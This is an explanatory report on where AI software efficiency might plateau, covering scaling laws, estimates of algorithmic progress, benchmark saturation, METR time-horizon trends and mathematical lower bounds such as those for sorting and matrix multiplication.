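# Where AI progress might plateau: the limits of software efficiency and how far humans are from them

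## What a ceiling on AI software would mean

Modern AI systems learn from examples. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model predicts the next token of a text (a fragment averaging about three quarters of a word), and a learning algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make later predictions more accurate. This takes a vast amount of arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. They write the totals in powers of ten, so 1e24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude (OOM).

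Every year developers need less computation to reach the same level of ability, several times less by most estimates. The trend must end somewhere, since no system can learn a skill without any computation, but nobody knows where. If the end is near, further progress will depend on building more and better computers. If it is far off, AI could become far more capable on today's computers.

### Software, better chips and more chips

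Forethought's research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) traces AI progress to three sources: better software, better chip technology and the production of more chips. Chip technology covers the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML.

Physics and engineering set the ceilings on both kinds of hardware progress. Forethought estimates that chips could do about six OOMs more computation per joule before approaching Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. It estimates that chip production could grow by about five OOMs using energy captured on Earth, based on a hundredfold rise in the share of electricity that goes to AI chips multiplied by a roughly 3,000-fold rise in the energy the economy captures. Neither estimate depends on what program the chips run, whereas the ceiling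 on software depends on the least computation that any algorithm would need for a given feat of learning or reasoning.

Software here means everything that improves AI other than more computation. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, include the model's architecture, the training algorithm, the methods for obtaining good data, the adjustments that developers make after the main training, and the "scaffolding" around a finished model, such as a program that lets it use a web browser. Some of these gains are hard to express as savings in computation. ChatGPT, for example, was a version of an existing model, GPT-3.5, that OpenAI had modified for dialogue. It was far more useful than the original, but Eth and Davidson see no obvious way to measure that progress. Savings in computation are easier to measure, and developers can generally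 turn them into new abilities by training a larger model for the same money.

### Training efficiency and effective compute

The usual measure of AI software is training efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level of capability. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, explains this with a curve that plots capability against training computation. A better method shifts the curve to the left, so a developer can reach the same capability with less computation, or a higher capability with the same amount.

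Effective compute expresses the second option as a single number, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since a reference date. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 1e26 FLOP, then makes its training methods ten times as efficient. Its next run of 1e26 FLOP counts as 1e27 FLOP of effective compute, because the old methods would have needed 1e27 FLOP to produce an equally capable model. If the laboratory also uses ten times as much physical computation, effective compute rises to 1e28 FLOP. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an early application of the measure, estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018, with a factor of 300,000 from physical computation and 25 from better algorithms.

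The multiplication makes the simplifying assumption that a better method helps by the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most of the gains depend on scale, with large training runs benefiting more than small ones. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, also distorts the measure. The Epoch AI post cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took only 3% as much computation to train. But the teacher had to be trained first. Distillation reduces the computation needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it does not let a laboratory surpass its best model on the same computing budget.

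The effective limit is the highest software efficiency possible on given hardware. The distance from today's methods to this limit is also measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs). As a hypothetical example, if today's methods need 1e26 FLOP to produce a certain level of capability and the best possible method would need 1e20, six OOMs of improvement remain.

Two other kinds of efficiency could have their own ceilings. Inference efficiency is how little computation a finished model needs each time someone uses it. However little computation training took, the model must still do the work of producing an answer. Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. It cannot improve past the point where the examples contain too little information to determine what the learner must know. Progress on one kind of efficiency does not guarantee progress on another.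 For instance, a method that goes over scarce examples many times needs less data but more computation.

### The scaling law

How ability grows with computation is a matter of measurement, and the standard formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text, and fitted this equation to the results:

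L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the data.

- **E** is the irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable, and even an ideal predictor could not know which name a novelist will choose for a character. This error remains however large the model and its data.
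- **A/N^a** is the penalty for finite size. A model with few parameters cannot represent all the patterns in the text.
- **B/D^b** is the penalty for limited training. A model that has seen little text has not learned all that its size would allow.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to be trained on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion as compute increases, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier guidance was to use ten times as much compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. To test their rule, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of compute as Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion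 tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests.

The rule has held up better than the original constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data and found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected values (E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366) again imply a ratio of about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, deliberately distorted the parameter counts and found that the main results withstood sizable errors.

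With the corrected constants, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97 and Gopher a loss of about 2.00. The difference is little more than 1%, yet Chinchilla scored over 7% better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. So a small reduction in loss towards E can come with a large difference in ability. By the same formula, a developer who kept to 300 billion tokens would have needed about 2.2 trillion parameters to match Chinchilla's loss, and nearly seven times as much computation as Chinchilla used. Dividing the budget differently between parameters and tokens was therefore a software gain of almost one OOM.

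The ceiling on software is set by the least computation a learner needs to come within a given distance of E. E itself is not that ceiling, because it is a property of the text and would be the same for any learner that used it. In the formula, better software shrinks A and B or raises the exponents, and the fit doesn't show how far that can go.

The formula also shows why the most efficient model to train may not be the cheapest to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Meta trained LLaMA-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. If the corrected constants applied to it (they come from other models and other text, so this is only an illustration), a model with 33 billion parameters trained on 660 billion tokens would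 reach the same loss with less than a fifth of the training computation. But the smaller model uses only about a quarter as much computation for each token it reads or writes, so for a company with many users, the savings from running it outweigh the extra cost of training it.

### Four meanings of "plateau"

People mean different things when they say that AI has reached a plateau. Scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, level off once systems answer nearly all of it correctly. Progress can also slow without stopping. One method can stop yielding improvements and another replace it, as when the Transformer, the architecture of today's language models, displaced an older design called the LSTM. Finally, AI could reach an effective limit, where no method, known or unknown, would do better on the same hardware. Only this last case is a ceiling as this section uses the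 word. Forethought notes that progress could slow long before that limit because of diminishing returns, regulation or other causes.

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how little a full score implies. It is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, most of them written by professors and postdoctoral researchers. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. A few days later, Wolf (2025) gave a figure of 6.3% in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. Epoch AI suggested on its website at the time that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one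 problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated.

The first and last scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the problems and removed 7, which left 43, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. When an answer key is wrong, correct answers are marked wrong, so scores can level off below 100% because of faults in the test. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original set. That access probably does not explain the rise in scores, at least up to the spring, because GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems that OpenAI could not see (55%) than on those it could (25%).

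AI systems evidently still had much room to improve in mathematics after they saturated Tier 4. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five systems 68 unsolved problems, with a budget of $300 per problem and a requirement that every proof pass a computer check. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, which 量子位 reports as two problems, and the other four solved none. Progress had also continued in other subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts Astra at 166 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks. That is two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The rise in Tier 4 scores from about 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months is not a slowdown and gives no sign that current methods are exhausted. However, these scores do not measure how much computation training took, so they cannot show how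 close a system is to the effective limit.

### Two distances to estimate

No one can observe the effective limit directly, so researchers use human learning as an intermediate reference point. Forethought puts human lifetime learning, the computation that a brain performs from birth to adult expertise, at about 1e24 FLOP. Researchers can then ask separately how far current AI is from the efficiency of human learning and how far human learning is from the effective limit. Measured in orders of magnitude, these two distances add up to the total room for better software, which Forethought roughly estimates at 12 orders of magnitude.

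The gap between AI and human efficiency may differ greatly in size from the gap between human efficiency and the limit. AI training could be wasteful compared with a human childhood while the brain is close to the best that any learner can do. Software would then improve a great deal and stop near the human level of efficiency. The brain could also be one workable design among many, and a poor one compared with what is possible. Training runs and estimates of the brain's computation provide evidence about the first gap. The second is harder to estimate because no learner more efficient than a human exists for comparison, so the evidence has to come from mathematics, physics and what biologists know about how brains came to be as they are.

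## How fast AI algorithms have improved, and how far the trend can be trusted

How long AI software can keep improving depends on how much room is left and how fast developers use it up. If 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of improvement remain, as Forethought roughly estimates, a threefold improvement every year would exhaust them in about 25 years, and a tenfold improvement in 12. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of the actual pace that vary far more widely, from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

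### Measuring the pace

All of these estimates measure how much less computation is needed to reach the same capability a year later. If one model needed 1e24 FLOP to reach a certain test score and a model released a year later needed 2.5e23, software became four times as efficient in that year.

An early application of the method used AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, researchers could match its accuracy with 1/44 of the training compute, so the compute required fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends on the level of performance the researcher picks. Early models can reach an easy target by using more compute, so better algorithms seem to have contributed little. For a hard target, early models might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute, so algorithms seem to explain nearly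 all of the progress.

For language models, the usual historical figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and replaced the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D with "effective" quantities that grow with the calendar year:

N_eff = N × exp(g(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × exp(h(Y − Y0))

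Y is the year of the model, Y0 is a reference year, and g and h are growth rates that the researchers estimate from the data. The formula treats a later model as if it were larger and trained on more text than it was. Using data on hundreds of language models, the researchers found that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8-fold a year, which most people round to three.

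The formula makes software quality depend only on the date, as if all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, concedes in his review for Epoch AI that the objection could be devastating.

A second difficulty is that loss on a text says little about what developers add after the main training, while any single benchmark saturates too soon to show a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale. Their formula gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D (a different D from the one above):

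score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The scale can compare two models that never took the same test, because other models' scores link the tests. On this scale, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, with a range from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold.

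The highest recent estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's performance falls. For each performance level on an index of ten benchmarks, the paper draws a line through the successive models that reached that level with record-low compute. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

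The individual lines vary widely. In the full version of the post, the training compute needed for a score of 45 falls about 30,000-fold a year, and the compute needed for a score of 50 falls 2.1-fold, based on two models released a month apart. One commenter suspected that two models with unusually inefficient training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. The author reran the analysis without them and got 44-fold for the average and the same 16-fold for the median, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter's other objections stand: newer models may have trained more directly for the benchmarks, and reasoning models get part of their score from extra computation when they run, which training compute doesn't include. The author expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

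Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier, because a follower can train on the leading model's outputs and knows that the goal is attainable. MIRI's figure is therefore much better evidence of how soon many developers will have today's abilities than of how fast the best systems improve.

Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI review is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, counting the training that follows the main run. He finds this rate hard to reconcile with what developers changed. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their designs do not look that different.

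### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT first released in November 2025, tries to find the individual changes behind the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or reverse one component of a system to see how much it contributed. The components included how a network represents word order, how it keeps its internal values in a workable range, and the algorithm that adjusts its parameters. Most of these improved efficiency less than twofold.

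All the changes together, including the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, made a small model 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from the literature for changes they had not tested. These were threefold for better data, 1.6-fold for better ways of cutting text into tokens, and twofold for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The combined gain was about 76-fold, which left a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

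To test whether scale explained the missing factor, they trained LSTMs and Transformers ranging from 1.6 million to between 20 and 30 million parameters and compared how fast the loss fell. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. As they grew, a modern Transformer and one built to the 2017 recipe improved at nearly the same rate.

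Extending these lines to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold since the LSTM:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data (the Chinchilla rule) | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

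The shares are measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. At 1e16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the whole decade, less than the paper's figure of 32-fold for ten years of Moore's law.

Suppose the LSTM's loss, above the irreducible part, falls with compute C as C^(−p), and the Transformer's falls faster, as C^(−q), with q larger than p. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM then needs compute proportional to C^(q/p). The Transformer's advantage is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, which is proportional to C^(q/p − 1), so it grows with C.

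A laboratory could adopt the Transformer, make no further algorithmic improvements, and still appear to make algorithmic progress by using more compute. If its compute grew 4.1 times a year, which is the trend for notable models, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage over the LSTM would grow about 63% a year. Its algorithms would show exponential improvement when measured against the LSTM but none when measured against the original Transformer. The advantage over the LSTM would stop growing if the laboratory stopped increasing its compute.

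Effective compute treats software efficiency and compute as if each could grow alone, but much of the measured growth in efficiency may have come from growth in compute. The historical rate of threefold a year therefore cannot simply be extrapolated to a world where compute stops growing, which is the case where a ceiling on software matters most. For the same reason, it is uncertain how far software has already advanced. Between 2012 and 2023, it improved by 4.3 orders of magnitude according to the 22,000-fold estimate, but by 1.3 when measured on small models.

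The weak point of the 2023 estimate is its extrapolation. As Epoch AI notes, the LSTM runs stayed below 1e17 FLOP, so the estimate extends the trend line by more than five orders of magnitude. A small error in either slope would change the answer greatly, although the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the slopes by 25%. They ran no experiments on data and covered innovations only up to 2023. They therefore left out reinforcement learning on reasoning, in which a model practises problems and learns from whether its answers were right. They cite an estimate that reasoning models gained the equivalent of ten times more pre-training compute, though these models also use more computation for each answer.

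### Shared methods, company secrets and compute

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) takes a different approach, statistically comparing 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. (Thompson is also one of Gundlach's co-authors.) Its regression predicts a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from the model's training compute, release period and developer. Ten times as much compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%.

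Methods that spread through the field made training 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year, which is close to the historical figure. Over roughly the same time, the compute used for the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, and calculate that the increase in compute would have been enough to produce the entire rise in the top score.

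Efficiency varied widely between companies. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft about 61 times. The regression doesn't identify the source of this advantage, which could just as easily be better data or help from a stronger "teacher" model as a better algorithm. Microsoft's Phi models, for instance, are known for their heavy use of synthetic data, which is text that other AI systems wrote for training.

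Efficiency varied almost as much within a single company. After allowing for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile got 41 times more out of their compute than models at the 10th. This spread is several times larger than the 7.5-fold trend, which is a reason to distrust any rate based on a few record-setting models. A model can set a record because the field has advanced or because it happens to suit the test.

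The regression behind the 7.5-fold figure gives compute the same effect in every period. If new methods made each unit of compute more productive at large scale, part of their contribution would therefore be counted as the effect of compute. This means the finding that compute dominates the frontier is consistent with Gundlach's account but not independent proof of it.

### One-off gains and their ceilings

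If a few large steps produced most of the past gain, future gains may depend on whether more such steps remain. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the field has been near the limit of its own approach for years. He sorts the improvements into kinds and asks which could compound indefinitely. He warns that he wrote the post quickly and has no experience training language models.

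He estimates that changes to the learning algorithm, other than the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He treats engineering for particular hardware separately. Such work can speed up a careless first version 20-fold, but the gains are limited because a chip cannot run at more than 100% of its capacity and a program cannot store a number in less than one bit. Engineers must redo this work for every new generation of chips, which keeps them busy but does not produce an exponential trend.

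Byrnes uses this to dispute a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithms improve about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that the figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and utilisation falls from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%, someone inside the company might record a 1.5-fold gain in software, even though the growth in compute already includes those chips.

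Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small open-source model that matched GPT-2 seven years later and cost $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2. He split the 600-fold saving into sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and eightfold from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to see whether his account could fit, and other divisions would fit as well.

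One of the readers who objected to Byrnes's account listed large training runs from 2019 to 2025 whose utilisation ranged only from 30% to 55%. That is less than a twofold difference, which leaves little room for a large gain from engineering. Byrnes accepted the figures, which fit his view that engineering mostly offsets the difficulty of larger clusters. The same reader complained that Gundlach's experiments covered only about six of the more than forty innovations the field has produced, and estimated that one of the missing ones, an optimiser called Muon, gives about a twofold gain. Gundlach replied that Muon and several others fall outside the period his paper covers.

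Byrnes excludes reasoning training and similar methods because he considers them changes that cannot be measured as efficiency gains. A commenter objected that they do save compute, since a small model with such training can match a larger one without it. This seems right on benchmarks. The historical estimates do not capture these savings because they measure how well models predict text, which this training was never meant to improve. Byrnes's figure of 30% a year therefore covers only one component of progress and leaves out much of what changed after 2023.

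He and his critics agree that data mattered a great deal. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, makes the general case, and Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested it. Patel and Han took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 1e19 FLOP per run. On a set of ten fairly easy tests, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The newest recipe and data together gained 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44-fold, so here too the improvements overlap.

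This kind of progress is limited because most of the collections were different selections from the same crawl of the web, and choosing better from a fixed supply of text can only help so much. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which might add to that supply. They also doubt that the result holds for large models, which can train on mediocre text without much harm. They think new model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment at 1e19 FLOP cannot measure.

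Work on algorithms has also continued. Millidge credits data with most of the progress in earlier years, but thinks algorithms contributed more in 2025 than before, as reinforcement learning started to work, new attention designs appeared, and Muon began to replace the standard optimiser.

The NanoGPT speedrun shows on a small scale what happens when many people try to speed up one fixed task. Since May 2024, contestants have competed to train GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model, to a set loss on a set dataset in the shortest time. A reader of Byrnes's post analysed how the record time fell as the number of records grew, and Google's Gemini model wrote the summary. The slope of time against number of records, on logarithmic scales, was −0.80 up to about the twelfth record and −0.53 afterwards, so doubling the number of records cut the time by about 43% at first and about 31% later.

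So the gains are shrinking along a steady curve, with no sign of a hard limit. The contest is also a poor guide to progress in the most advanced models, because some records didn't come from better learning (one gained 9% from a newer version of PyTorch, the programming library), and a method that helps only large models would never win.

### Whether a slowdown would show in advance

Many processes that end in a plateau follow an S-curve, in which growth speeds up, passes an inflection point and then slows towards a maximum. If AI progress follows such a curve, an early sign of the inflection point would be valuable. Most people look for one in data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates each system's time horizon, which is how long a human professional takes to do the software tasks that the system completes half the time.

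METR fitted an exponential curve to 12 leading models in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It noted that the first part of an S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential, so nobody can tell from the data whether or when growth will level off until it starts to.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani claimed that growth in AI capabilities had already begun to slow. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

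The comparison unfairly favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. Their curve has an extra parameter, and they fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of minutes. An error of 10% is a few seconds for an early model and a quarter of an hour for a recent one, so a fit in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest few points. They tested the curve only on the data used to fit it, and they present it as a plausible alternative to exponential growth rather than a forecast.

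Later measurements are strong evidence against that first curve. An S-curve of this type is at half its final height at the inflection point, here June 2025, so horizons should never have risen above twice their level at that time. GPT-5 came out two months later, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put its horizon at 214 minutes. Even twice that is only about seven hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the most its tasks can measure reliably. METR had changed its set of tasks since the data that Ge and colleagues used, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

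Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data up to that last model. They question how well minutes measure difficulty, though they do not dispute the exponential growth. In their estimate, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The shape of the time-horizon curve thus depends partly on the unit, and a slowdown or speed-up in the time horizon does not necessarily mean one in ability.

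Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which is harder to dismiss. It treats capability as a product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. They estimate that the first curve passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that the second would do so in June 2026. The model's predictions nearly match METR's exponential until July 2026, then flatten. METR's series in Nguyen and Fithian's data ends in May, too early to test the model. GPT-6 Astra set a new high on Epoch AI's general index in September, but one more increase is compatible with either curve.

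They prove, more generally, that if several technologies multiply one another's effects and level off one after another, the total keeps rising at a gradually falling rate until the last of them has levelled off. A new technology that arrives in time can restore the rate, as reasoning training may have done in 2024. To forecast the plateau from such a curve, we would need to know how many more technologies of that size remain to be found, and we can't infer that from past scores.

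## Limits that mathematics sets on algorithms and learning

Software on a given computer has a maximum possible score on any test with a time limit, although nobody can work out that maximum from past scores. The limit exists because a computer with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many different programs. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the number of programs that fit in it has at most about 2.4 trillion digits. If every one of those programs took the test, at least one would get the highest score, and no software could beat it on that machine.

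The argument doesn't establish how high the top score is. It would hold whether the best program were 5% or a trillion times more efficient than today's. Which program is best also depends on the test. On a fixed list of questions, a program that stores the answers will beat any program that works them out. To find a limit on efficiency, mathematicians need a lower bound, a proof that every possible method for a task takes at least a certain amount of work.

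### Sorting and its proven floor

Suppose a program has to put five items in order and can learn about them only by comparing two at a time. Five items have 5! = 120 possible orders. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so six comparisons can distinguish at most 2^6 = 64 orders, and seven at most 128. Any method will therefore sometimes need at least seven comparisons. For n items, the lower bound on the worst case is log2(n!), rounded up.

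Bubble sort, a simple method, runs through the list again and again and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and then merges the two. In the worst case they need this many comparisons:

| Items | Proven floor | Merge sort | Bubble sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 22 | 25 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 8,530 | 8,977 | 499,500 |
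| 1,000,000 | 18.5 million | 19.0 million | 500 billion |

For a million items, switching from bubble sort to merge sort cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of about 26,000, or more than four orders of magnitude. No sorting method that relies on comparisons can reduce that number by more than about another 2%.

The floor is sometimes lower than the true minimum. For twelve items, the formula gives 29 comparisons, but an exhaustive computer search showed that 30 are necessary. The floor also applies only to methods that sort by comparing items. If a million items are all known to be whole numbers from 0 to 999, a program can count how often each number occurs and write the numbers out in order, without comparing any two items.

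*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that AI algorithms will level off as sorting algorithms did. In its account, the largest gains in sorting came early, between bubble sort (1956) and quicksort (1959), and later methods were only slightly better. But sorting levelled off because it had nearly reached the proven minimum number of comparisons. Merge sort, which dates from 1945, was already within a few per cent of that minimum. Nobody has proved a comparable minimum for learning. When a reader objected that AI still uses data very inefficiently compared with humans, the author agreed that the argument about algorithms was the weakest of the post's five.

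### Matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in AI training goes into multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. For two n-by-n grids, the textbook method takes about n³ multiplications. The answer has n² entries, so the work cannot grow more slowly than n². The best possible exponent is therefore between 2 and 3, but for more than fifty years nobody has known its exact value.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. A program can treat a large grid as a 2×2 arrangement of smaller ones and multiply those the same way. Every doubling of n then multiplies the work by seven rather than eight, which gives an exponent of log2(7), or about 2.81.

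By 1990 the matrix multiplication exponent was 2.3755. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) recounts that over the next 36 years mathematicians improved it only in the third decimal place, to 2.371177. In October 2026, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered it by another 0.00002. There was also a proof that a broad version of the method behind these records could never get below 2.3078. Also in October 2026, OpenAI released three papers, which it credits to an unnamed AI model, that lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25.

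Li traces the jump to a single idea. In a 1987 construction by Strassen, one index is a row number in half of a sum and a column number in the other half, which stopped mathematicians from combining the halves into one larger product. The new technique can combine them when it works with very many copies at once. Applying it to Strassen's construction lowers his bound from 2.479 to 2.322, which is already better than any bound from the decades in between.

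Other mathematicians soon reproduced the result. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, proved it for every field, meaning any number system with the four usual operations. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit algorithm. Amanov and colleagues also showed that no combination of the proof's ingredients can give a bound below 9/4, though a method with different ingredients got past the earlier barrier at 2.3078.

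On 24 November OpenAI released a much stronger claim, that no method of any kind can beat an exponent of 9/4. The proof works by contradiction. If a faster method existed, one could use it to compress networks that check lists for repeated entries below the smallest size such networks can have. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he never expected a proof that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. He also recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2, which is wrong if the proof holds.

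The lower bound has had less independent scrutiny than the algorithm. OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) that this version covered only calculations without division. A later article, *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Kasanmascheff), describes it as covering division too, but not a related bound for grids of each particular size. Kasanmascheff also mentions a September paper by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun, who claims that the exponent is 2. The two claims cannot both be right, and the computer-checked one has better support.

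Even knowing the exact exponent would not settle how many multiplications small matrices need. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) collects methods that use 23 multiplications for 3×3 matrices and cites a proof from October 2026 that at least 21 are necessary. It is still unknown whether 21 or 22 can be enough for ordinary numbers.

For AI, the gains so far are theoretical. Large language models multiply grids with sides of around 10,000, and at that size n^2.25 is a thousand times smaller than n³. But these formulas leave out overhead, which was so large in the earlier record methods that they would be faster only on grids too big for any computer to store. The minimum work for exact matrix multiplication also doesn't set a minimum for learning, because neural networks tolerate approximate answers and better designs, such as mixture-of-experts models, can need fewer multiplications.

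### How often algorithms improve

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to trace the history of 113 "algorithm families" across computer science, according to VentureBeat's *Improved algorithms may be more important for AI performance than faster hardware*. A family includes all the algorithms that solve the same problem. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, considered only exact algorithms, which guarantee the right answer, and counted 25 in the sorting family alone.

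Around half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to transform how and where people could use them. For problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% of families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

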